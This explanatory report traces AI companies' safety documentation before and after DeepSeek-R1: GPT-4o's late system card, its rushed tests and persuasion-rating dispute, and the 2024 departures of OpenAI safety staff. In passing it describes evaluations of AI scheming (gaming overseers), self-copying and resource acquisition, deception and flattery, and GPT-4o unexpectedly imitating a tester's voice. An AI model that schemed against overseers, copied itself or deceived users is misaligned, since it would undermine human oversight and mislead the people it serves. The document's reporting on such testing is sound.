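# Lapses in AI safety documentation before DeepSeek-R1, and what they imply about the lapses of spring 2025

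## What safety reports are for, and why the record before January 2025 matters

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes about one of its models, covering the safety tests it ran, the risks it knows of and the safeguards it has added. Google and several other developers call theirs model cards, a name from a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. The two terms overlap so much that "system card" can refer to both. In 2024 and early 2025, companies published these reports voluntarily, having promised governments that they would.

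In spring 2025 Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released major models whose safety reports came late, contained little, or did not exist. Many observers blamed a race that began when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. That explanation assumes that the same companies had documented their models properly, or at least better, before R1. The assumption can be checked against their launches in the year before R1.

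### What a system card contains, and who reads it

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now commonly publish the results of their pre-release tests in a card, along with basic facts about the model's training and limitations. Cards otherwise differ a great deal. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of AI documentation, compares several recent ones. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has the most extensive safety tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by several outside organisations, an assessment of biological risks, and checks for deception and flattery. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 gives more detail on how the model behaves when it acts on its own and whether it games the goals its developers set. Google's card for Gemini 3 covers training data, architecture and sustainability as well as safety results.

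Those documents date from late 2025, so it would be unfair to expect a 2024 card to match their length. Some cards also contain little about safety. The same review found that, across 100 model cards, technical categories were present in more than 90%, while safety-critical categories were often present in less than 50%.

A card is most useful to people who cannot see inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list users, insurers, investors and policymakers, who all bear some of the risk of a model they have little ability to inspect. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation gives government officials the evidence to avoid both too much and too little caution, and some time to prepare for dangerous capabilities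 before they arrive.

A card is the company's own account of itself. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. So a published card is fairly weak evidence that a model is safe. But when a card is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the company ran any tests at all.

### How a card differs from a safety framework

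A safety framework is a policy that a company writes in advance and applies to all its most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines frameworks as policies on how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Much of their content is conditional. For example, a company may commit to adding certain protections or holding a model back if tests show that the model can give real help to a novice building a biological weapon.

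OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, and its system cards report the results of applying it. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a scorecard that rates risk as low, medium, high or critical. Under the framework's rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* (April 2025) was the first under a revised framework. It reports the internal Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that neither model reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

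The framework is the rule, and the card is where a company shows that it applied the rule to a particular model. Someone who has only the framework knows only what the company intended. This distinction matters for 2025 because the number of frameworks grew in the same year that critics complained of missing cards. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November, more than double the number at the start of the year.

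### The two promises

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth commitment of *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations conducted (including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as the company can responsibly disclose them), significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

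The commitment is fairly specific about what a report should contain but much less specific about when it should appear. The preamble describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public and to publish the results of risk assessments, but there is no deadline for a report. A company that publishes one three months after launch has arguably still met the commitment.

Which models count is also unclear. The commitments cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples. "Current" could mean July 2023, which would include nearly every flagship model of 2024 and 2025, or the day of each launch, which would exclude a model that only equals a rival's best. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which eight more companies signed in September 2023, instead covers models stronger than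 the company's own most advanced one. Neither text defines "significant" or addresses models that a company opens to the public under an experimental label.

Ee and O'Brien noted in 2023, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the commitments also leave open whether outside experts examine the model just before release or an earlier version that may change afterwards.

The second promise dates from 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, includes a pledge to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". In paragraph VII the companies also promise to "provide public transparency" on how they carry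 out their risk assessments and safety policies, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The scope here is wider than in the first White House text, because it includes models that only match the most advanced ones. But the duty to report is weaker. The text doesn't require a report for each launch, and a company could claim to satisfy paragraph VII with one general document. The only deadline is for the safety frameworks, which the companies were to publish by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

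Critics invoked both promises when Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. The newsletter Transformer argued within days that Google had broken its word, since the company's announcement called the model state-of-the-art and so placed it in scope. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, made a similar case in Fortune on 9 April. Google's spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The critics look right about scope under almost any reading of the promises. The wording supported Google on timing, but the delay did not serve the promises' purpose, because a report that arrives after millions of people have started using a model cannot inform their decision to start.

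*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators and notes that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments. Two scorers working separately agreed on about 76% of the marks, and the paper names vague wording in the commitments as a core source of the disagreement.

Wang and colleagues' evidence stops at 31 December 2024, three weeks before R1. OpenAI ranked first with 83% and Google third with 77%, against an average of 53%. These scores do not prove good behaviour before the race began, because the study gave credit for any documentation that existed by the cut-off date, however long after launch it had appeared. Where an indicator concerned a specific model, they looked only at each company's flagship. Even so, OpenAI missed two of the seven indicators on public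 reporting, those for limitations and for domains of appropriate use.

### The sequence of events

DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, and DeepSeek let anyone download it for free. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests at a much lower price, which startled investors and American developers.

- 13 May 2024: OpenAI launches GPT-4o. The two heads of its long-term safety team resign the same week.
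- 21 May 2024: Google, OpenAI and fourteen other companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- 8 August 2024: OpenAI publishes the GPT-4o system card.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model, with a card.
- 5 December 2024: OpenAI releases the full o1 with a card, and o1 pro, a setting that lets the same model spend more computation on each answer.
- 11 December 2024: Google opens Gemini 2.0 Flash to the public as an experimental release.
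- **20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.**
- 2 February 2025: OpenAI launches Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web. Its card follows on 25 February.
- 27 February 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 with a card.
- 25 March 2025: Google opens Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A first one follows in mid-April.
- 14 April 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a card.
- 16 April 2025: OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini with a card.

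Even this short list has late documentation before R1 and prompt documentation after it.

### Four measures

To compare launches that differ in so many ways, it helps to put the same few questions to each one.

1. **Does a report exist?** This is the crudest measure and the easiest to check. It also lets thin reports through, so the content still needs a look.
2. **How long after launch did it come?** The clock starts on the day the public could first use the model, whatever label the company put on the release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) explains why delay costs something: by the time results appear, a model may already have spread, and people have chosen it without them. The same study found that companies' later reports tend to be more comprehensive than those at launch, so a late report is not necessarily a careless one.
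3. **Was the tested version the released one?** Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often continue with post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model follows instructions, reasons and refuses. Results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the product. McCaslin and colleagues accordingly want every report to name the exact version tested and the safeguards active at the time. Testing a version without safeguards can be good practice, since it shows what the model could do if someone got around them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should report both kinds of test, and found that they rarely run both.
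4. **How long did testers have?** This covers a company's own staff and outside testers such as METR, Apollo Research and the government AI safety institutes. McCaslin and colleagues warn that teams working under intense time pressure are more likely to make errors and misjudgments. Their standard has companies state how long they allowed for interpreting results before release.

Anyone can settle the first two from public dates. The last two depend on what companies and testers choose to disclose, so that record is less complete, and a gap may mean only that nobody mentioned the figure.

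### Baseline, trend and break

A baseline is the record before an event, and it shows what would probably have happened anyway. Suppose a company published its safety reports 0, 20 and 40 days after its last three launches. Then a rival releases a startling product, and the company's next two reports come 60 and 80 days after launch. The five figures together show a continued trend, in which the delay grows by 20 days with each launch both before and after the rival's release, so they give no reason to think the rival changed anything. Someone who saw only the last two figures would miss the trend and blame the rival.

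If the later delays had been 90 and 150 days, the trend would have continued in the same direction, but faster. The event might then explain the extra delay, but not the whole delay. A sudden break would require a different earlier record, such as three reports published on launch day before one that took 90 days and one that never came.

Real records are messier than this. The companies made perhaps a dozen major launches in the period, so one unusual case could change the apparent trend. The four measures can also move in different directions, as when reports still appear on time but testers get fewer days to work. And a break in January 2025 would not by itself single out DeepSeek as the cause, because Donald Trump took office the day R1 came out, and his administration soon rescinded the previous government's executive order on AI.

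The larger danger lies in how people collect the cases. Missing safety reports make the news and reports published on launch day don't, so a list of known lapses is a biased sample. It leaves out the launches without lapses, which matter because three lapses in a season look more alarming out of four launches than out of twelve. Once journalists had caught one missing report in 2025, they also had reason to look for the next, whereas a similar gap in 2024 could pass with little notice. The list can therefore grow even if the companies' behaviour stays the same.

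The remedy is to count every launch, including those with proper reports. The companies' own archives are not enough for this, because they leave out launches that had no report. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for instance, is a list of its system cards and the addenda it publishes for updated models. A fair count has to start from the product announcements and then look for the report for each one.

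## GPT-4o: launched in May 2024, safety report in August

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, eight months before R1. The model is a single neural network that takes in text, images and sound and can produce all three. The launch post, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), summarized the safety work in a few paragraphs. OpenAI said it had tested the model under its Preparedness Framework and found no risk above medium in any category, and that more than 70 outside experts had done red-teaming. It said further details would come in a "forthcoming system card".

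OpenAI published the card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. The card for Deep Research came 23 days after launch, in February 2025, and Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came after about three weeks. Judged by delay alone, the GPT-4o lapse, which predates R1, was much worse than either of these later ones, though GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released with no card, is arguably worse still.

Because OpenAI released GPT-4o in stages, the figure of 87 days is accurate for the text model but badly overstates the delay for the voice mode.

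### What people could use in May

On launch day, OpenAI released GPT-4o with text and image inputs and text outputs. The company began rolling it out to both free and paying ChatGPT users, and offered it to developers at half the price of its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo.

The release did not include the talking assistant shown in the webcast. ChatGPT already had a voice feature, which chained three models: one turned speech into text, a second wrote a reply, and a third converted the reply to speech. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in "4o" mode is not running the new features yet*, pointed out that people who tried the app that week were still getting the old feature. On 16 May OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app explaining that the new one was coming.

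OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode to a small group of paying subscribers on 30 July and planned to reach the rest in the fall, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Starts Rolling Out 'Advanced Voice Mode' to ChatGPT Plus Users* (2024). The original target had been late June. VentureBeat linked the delay to a dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson, who accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, while OpenAI's announcement stressed the safety work it had done since demonstrating the feature. The system card came out nine days after the first users got voice mode and before most subscribers had access to it.

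According to the system card, more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, so testing continued for about six weeks after the launch on 13 May. The work had four phases, and in the last one 65 people tried near-final versions through the new voice mode in the iPhone app. OpenAI gives no dates for the phases, but the testing after launch probably dealt mostly with voice mode, which the public didn't have yet. A staged release is supposed to allow this kind of testing before a feature reaches the public.

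Testing of the voice mode found that, on rare occasions, the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. In one recording it burst out with "No!" and then continued in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI built a filter that compares the output with the approved voices and ends the conversation if it doesn't match. OpenAI also improved how often GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice, from 83% in an early version to 98% in the deployed one.

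The delay is harder to defend for text. Most of the tests for catastrophic risks covered the text and image abilities, which had been available to anyone with a ChatGPT account since May. OpenAI says in the card that it found no text or image risks beyond those in its earlier GPT-4 reports. If so, a text-only card should have been fairly short, and OpenAI could have published it at launch and added the voice results in August.

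### The ratings in the card

Under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI rated GPT-4o in four categories.

| Category | Rating | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each hacking puzzle, the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
| Biological threats | Low | The model scored 69% on an automated test of practical laboratory knowledge; OpenAI also compared people working with GPT-4o against people with only the internet |
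| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Text from the model beat professional writers in 3 of 12 comparisons |
| Autonomy | Low | The model scored 0% over 100 trials of the tasks it would need to copy itself and acquire resources |

The overall rating is the highest of the four, so GPT-4o counted as medium, the top level at which OpenAI could still release it.

The persuasion rating came from two studies. In the first, participants gave their opinions on political topics after reading articles by GPT-4o, chatting with it, or reading articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three cases out of twelve, which was just enough to raise its rating from low to medium. The second study tested the voice mode on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human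 recordings did, and its spoken conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. The effects had almost disappeared a week later. OpenAI rated the voice mode as low.

The card also includes results from two outside testers, METR and Apollo Research, who worked on GPT-4o only after the text model was public. METR gave it 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and saw no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo tested for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which means gaming its overseers to reach its own goal, and thought GPT-4o unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. These results are reassuring, but they came too late to affect the decision to launch.

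### A week for the tests

On 12 July, 60 days after the model's launch and with its system card still unpublished, The Washington Post reported on how OpenAI had carried out the catastrophic-risk tests. The story relied on three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They alleged that company leaders had set a May launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush through the new testing process to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one of them told the paper. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the tests took one week.

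A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests had taken place within one week and said that the schedule was "squeezed" but the week had been enough. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said that OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future.

Both sides therefore agree about the week of testing but disagree about whether it was enough. The preparedness team member made some decent points. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the card, OpenAI describes tests throughout development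 and then "a final sweep before model launch", which is consistent with his account. The week was probably that final sweep rather than the model's only safety testing.

But the same account contains the best evidence against the company. If its leaders were making a fallback plan in April, they knew weeks ahead that time would be short and kept the date anyway. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results and advises on release, that the group would have little time to study them. The group's review should catch mistakes made by a tired testing team.

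One fairly innocent explanation is that GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework, and first attempts at a complicated process often go badly. The team member's verdict ("Let's not do it again") fits this. But William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, which suggests that the habit predated GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who resigned as a head of the long-term safety team days after the launch, complained publicly that safety had lost out to products.

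The Post's long, critical story about OpenAI's safety promises to the White House never mentions the missing system card, although the promises covered it and it was two months late at the time. Google's missing card, by contrast, was news within days in spring 2025.

### The persuasion result after the launch

The second press account came from The Wall Street Journal on 27 September 2024, two days after Murati announced that she was leaving. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), a summary of the article, attributes the complaints about rushed launches and inadequate testing to employees, without giving their number. According to Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), the Journal reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that the model was too risky and had not been tested enough. The new allegation was that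 a later analysis had found that GPT-4o's persuasion risk exceeded OpenAI's own limit.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) separately confirmed parts of this for Fortune in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, drawing on current and former employees and others who knew the company, all anonymous. They had multiple sources for the parts of the timeline that they shared with the Journal, but they attribute most of the detail on testing to one person familiar with the rollout. This person said that testing took nine days, with staff working more than 20 hours a day. The Post reported a week, but both reports almost certainly describe the same rush. By launch day the safety team had reached a preliminary view that the model was safe but had not finished or verified all its tests. Some time afterwards, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed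 the persuasion threshold and told colleagues that the right rating might be high.

A high rating before launch would have blocked the release. OpenAI replied that the higher scores came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's real risk. It stood by its medium rating and added that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May.

OpenAI's reply about method is plausible. The original rating depended on three of twelve comparisons, so a modest change in the study's design could easily have changed it. Persuasion is also hard to measure before a release, as an outside safety researcher later told Fortune (2025). But if the later tests could go wrong without a deadline, the tests that staff ran in nine days could also have gone wrong, in the opposite direction. OpenAI also did not specify the flaw in its reply to Fortune. The appeal to hundreds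 of millions of users is weaker, since a model that was unusually good at changing people's minds would not produce obvious accidents to count.

The card does not mention the dispute. It rates persuasion as borderline medium and describes the two studies behind the rating. Kahn and colleagues do not date the later tests, so it is unclear whether OpenAI already had the higher scores on 8 August. If it did, it should have published them with its reasons for rejecting them, so that readers could judge the supposed flaw. The public learned of the result from newspapers seven weeks after the card and more than four months after the launch.

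A dispute like this would matter less today, because OpenAI has since downgraded persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o came closest to the limit. It did so when it revised the framework in April 2025, less than a year after the launch. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that this was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. The outside researcher thought it reasonable for OpenAI to handle such risks through its terms of service.

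### The deadline was Google's conference

OpenAI held its webcast on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened I/O, its annual developer conference. According to Kahn and colleagues' sources, OpenAI chose the date because it knew Google would announce a range of AI features and tease a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's, and it wanted to get attention first. The safety teams asked Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, despite objections from the commercial side, but this time she said the date could not move.

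OpenAI denies this and says that only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with the timing. Fortune (2024), reporting from the conference that week, called GPT-4o a preemptive launch. Google also tried to preempt its rival. About 45 minutes before OpenAI's webcast, it posted a video of its own assistant answering questions about a live camera feed, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tried To Steal OpenAI's Thunder 45 Minutes Prior To OpenAI's GPT-4o* (2024) noted.

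OpenAI was also under financial pressure. According to Kahn and colleagues, it was losing billions of dollars a year and needed to persuade investors that it still led the field. By the autumn it was seeking to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. Neither they nor the Post mentions a Chinese competitor.

Pressure from an American rival with an upcoming conference was enough to make OpenAI rush its tests before the May 2024 launch and publish its report three months late, so R1 wasn't needed to cause this behavior. Murati had reportedly been able to delay some earlier launches but could not, or would not, delay this one, which suggests that the pressure was already growing. That account comes from a single anonymous source, so it is weak evidence on its own.

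R1 may nonetheless have made things worse. In May 2024 OpenAI still gave its risk ratings on launch day, promised a system card, and held back the riskiest feature for more than two months. It also promised, through Held, more time for testing. If its later launches had less testing time and less documentation than GPT-4o, then its practices had declined from an already poor starting point.

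## Safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024

On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, both heads of its long-term safety team announced they were leaving. More safety researchers left over the next six months, and by November OpenAI had disbanded two of their teams. All of this happened before R1, so if the departures explain why OpenAI documented some of its models badly in 2025, part of the decline had begun before DeepSeek could have influenced it.

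Most of the best-known people who left OpenAI in 2024 did research on future AI systems and had little to do with testing or documenting the next release. The few who did work on safety reports attracted less attention.

### Spring: Kokotajlo, Sutskever and Leike

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April 2024. He wrote on his LessWrong forum page, quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". OpenAI defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

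Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had been on the board that briefly fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. His parting statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *OpenAI: Exodus*, contains no criticism. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally.

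Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, at first posted only "I resigned". On 17 May he explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted much more effort on security, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact. His complaint therefore went beyond his own team's resources, though he did not mention system cards.

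OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. One of the team's roughly 20 members told TechCrunch that the company often denied requests for even a fraction of that amount. On the day of Leike's explanation, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team (Fortune, 2024). Scott Aaronson, who was a member, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting the team up and merging it into others.

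Altman agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer statement in which they pointed to the Preparedness Framework and said it would be fine if the company's safety bar delayed releases. The statement came within days of the rushed GPT-4o launch.

### Summer: Madry, Schulman and the headcount estimate

In July OpenAI changed the leadership of its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. The change got less attention than the May resignations but matters more for documentation, because the risk ratings in the system cards come from the team's results. According to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, the company moved Aleksander Madry from head of the team to another job at OpenAI, working on AI reasoning. Altman said on 23 July that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian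 Weng were taking over. Verdict quotes him as calling this part of "unifying our safety work". Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the work.

John Schulman, another co-founder, left for the rival company Anthropic in August. The Decoder reported that he had been due to take over Leike's position. He wanted to concentrate on alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) and return to hands-on technical work. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), he said his departure was not due to a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He added that company leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", according to NBC DFW.

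Schulman's statement, made only three months after Leike's, contradicts it fairly directly. OpenAI may have become more generous after the embarrassment of May, or Schulman may have been polite. His move to Anthropic, where Leike had also gone, probably doesn't reveal much about his view of OpenAI, because he left Anthropic too after about six months, to join the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

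On 26 August, Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained. He described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. Besides Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, the article names seven researchers who had left: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov.

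An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record on capability and safety, and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute the figures, but they are one former employee's rounded estimate, given four months after he left. It is also unclear whether he counted new hires. Goldman notes that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar work.

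By October, Fortune (2024) was applying the figure to a much larger group than the 30 people Kokotajlo had in mind, writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. Safety Systems, the department that works on the safety of current models, had more than 80 members in November, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*. OpenAI may well have lost half of its long-term safety researchers, but that doesn't mean it lost half of the people who test and document its products.

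Kokotajlo also alleged a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying side of the company had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He was talking about research papers, but a company that worries about how a paper on risk will look has similar reasons to worry about how a system card will look.

### Autumn: Brundage, Weng, Campbell and Adler

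Miles Brundage, who later became the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, announced his departure on 23 October. He was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, and his team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for more powerful systems. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he was leaving because he wanted to work on topics he had no time for, publish with fewer constraints and be less biased, and because he had already told the executives and board much of what he thought about the gaps in OpenAI's readiness.

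Brundage's post was much milder than Leike's statement. Its most quoted line is that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, but he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He thought OpenAI's publication rules were reasonable in principle, though too restrictive for him, and he encouraged people to work there.

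OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage was handing some projects to Josh Achiam, who was building a team called Mission Alignment.

Weng announced on 8 November that she would leave a week later, after seven years at OpenAI. She had become vice president of research and safety in August. Press reports of her announcement mention no complaint about safety. WIRED later reported that she left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's start-up. In a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by AiNews, OpenAI said it was confident the Safety Systems team would continue to play a key role.

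Rosie Campbell left at the end of November. She had led a team called Policy Frontiers, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Hers is the clearest case of one departure leading to another. In a message to colleagues, which she also published, she wrote that after Brundage's departure and the end of AGI Readiness, she thought she could do more for safe AGI from outside. Some of the past year's changes and the loss of so many colleagues had also unsettled her. She asked those who remained to take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's approach to safety would not be enough for much more powerful systems.

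Steven Adler, who had led safety work for product launches, left in mid-November but announced it only in late January 2025, in a post a week after R1's release. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and describing an equilibrium in which even a responsible company faces rivals who cut corners to catch up. R1 may have affected how he wrote the post, but he had resigned two months before the model came out.

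Of these eight people, only Kokotajlo and Leike gave OpenAI's conduct on safety as their main reason for leaving, though Campbell came close to doing so. Brundage and Adler criticized the industry as a whole more than OpenAI. Sutskever, Schulman and Weng did not criticize OpenAI's safety work in their announcements.

A departing employee's silence is poor evidence that they were content, though. Until the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to Mowshowitz. William Saunders, who resigned from Superalignment in February, at first answered "no comment" when people asked why, and later publicly criticized the company's rushed launches. After the terms became public,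 Altman promised to fix them, so the later friendly statements by Schulman and Brundage deserve more trust than Sutskever's.

### Who worked on the safety reports

| Person | Left | Known work on system cards or risk tests |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Co-wrote a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, which the o1 card cites |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | No specific role known |
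| Jan Leike | May | No specific role known |
| John Schulman | August | Sat on the safety committee that OpenAI created in May 2024 |
| Miles Brundage | October | Led the teams that started OpenAI's external red-teaming and drove its "first several" system cards |
| Lilian Weng | November | Ran Safety Systems, shared charge of Preparedness from July, and contributed to the o1 card |
| Steven Adler | November | Led safety programs for product launches and co-wrote tests of persuasion and biological risk |
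| Rosie Campbell | November | Worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and co-wrote two persuasion tests |

The safety staff most involved in documentation left OpenAI between late October and the end of November 2024. In about five weeks, the company lost a manager whose teams had produced its early cards, the head of the department responsible for current models, and two people who had designed tests it was still using. The people whose resignations drew press coverage in May had the least to do with documentation.

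The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), published on 5 December, lists 74 contributors and marks five as former employees who did the work while at the company: Weng, Uesato, Fred von Lohmann, Mianna Chen and Neil Chowdhury. Chowdhury was the first-named author of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and co-wrote a test of whether models can do machine learning research. Of the ten leavers in Goldman's article, only Uesato is listed as a contributor, so the exodus Kokotajlo described barely overlaps with the group that produced the card.

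Five out of 74 is about 7%, a small loss by headcount. The list also includes several people who took over from those who had left or moved, such as Candela, Patwardhan and Johannes Heidecke, who succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems. Madry is on it too, despite his reassignment. But a headcount gives everyone equal weight, and losing the head of a department could matter more than losing several of its members.

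### Did the departures weaken the reports?

The case that these departures contributed to the lapses of spring 2025 rests mainly on timing and on Brundage's account of his work. He says his teams pushed OpenAI to start writing system cards, and five months after he left, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. Its stated reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A company with more than 80 people in Safety Systems could surely have written a short card, but perhaps by then it had no senior person who would insist on one.

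The departures could plausibly have caused lapses in documentation, but no witness has described this happening. The best evidence against it is GPT-4o. Brundage, Weng, Schulman, Adler and Campbell all still worked at OpenAI in May, when it launched that model after rushed tests and without a system card, so their later departures can't have caused that lapse. Leike's explanation suggests that the resignations and the late card both happened because the company was giving priority to products.

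Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* similarly says that an April 2025 report of shortened safety tests seems to confirm what Leike had said a year earlier. The report is consistent with his complaint, but Leike was mainly worried about the next generations of models, and a general complaint about priorities would fit almost any later lapse.

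OpenAI also kept publishing cards on launch day after the November departures, for o1 in December, GPT-4.5 in February and o3 in April. The o1 card was flawed because OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests on an earlier version of the model, but it was on time, unlike GPT-4o's. If losing these people had severely impaired the work, the damage should have appeared first in the cards for the biggest launches.

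The departures look more like a symptom of OpenAI's changed priorities than a cause of its documentation lapses, at least for 2024. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card late while Brundage and the others still worked there. Their leaving may still have contributed to later lapses, such as OpenAI never publishing a card for GPT-4.1. When people leave because a company has changed its priorities, fewer remain to object to the next lapse.

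Most of the evidence that could settle this is inside OpenAI. Outsiders don't know how many people worked on cards each year, who decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need one, or whether anyone objected. Brundage's phrase "first several" suggests that other teams had taken over the cards well before October 2024, in which case his departure would have mattered less, but he doesn't give a date. Outsiders also have no turnover rate for the rest of the company for comparison. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, and many people who had no connection to safety left in the same period.

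### Preparedness changes hands again in April 2025

On 14 April 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.1, Candela announced on LinkedIn that he was no longer head of Preparedness. He had stepped down about three weeks earlier to become an "intern" on a healthcare team, after years as a manager. He said he moved because he wanted to return to building things, and he made no complaint.

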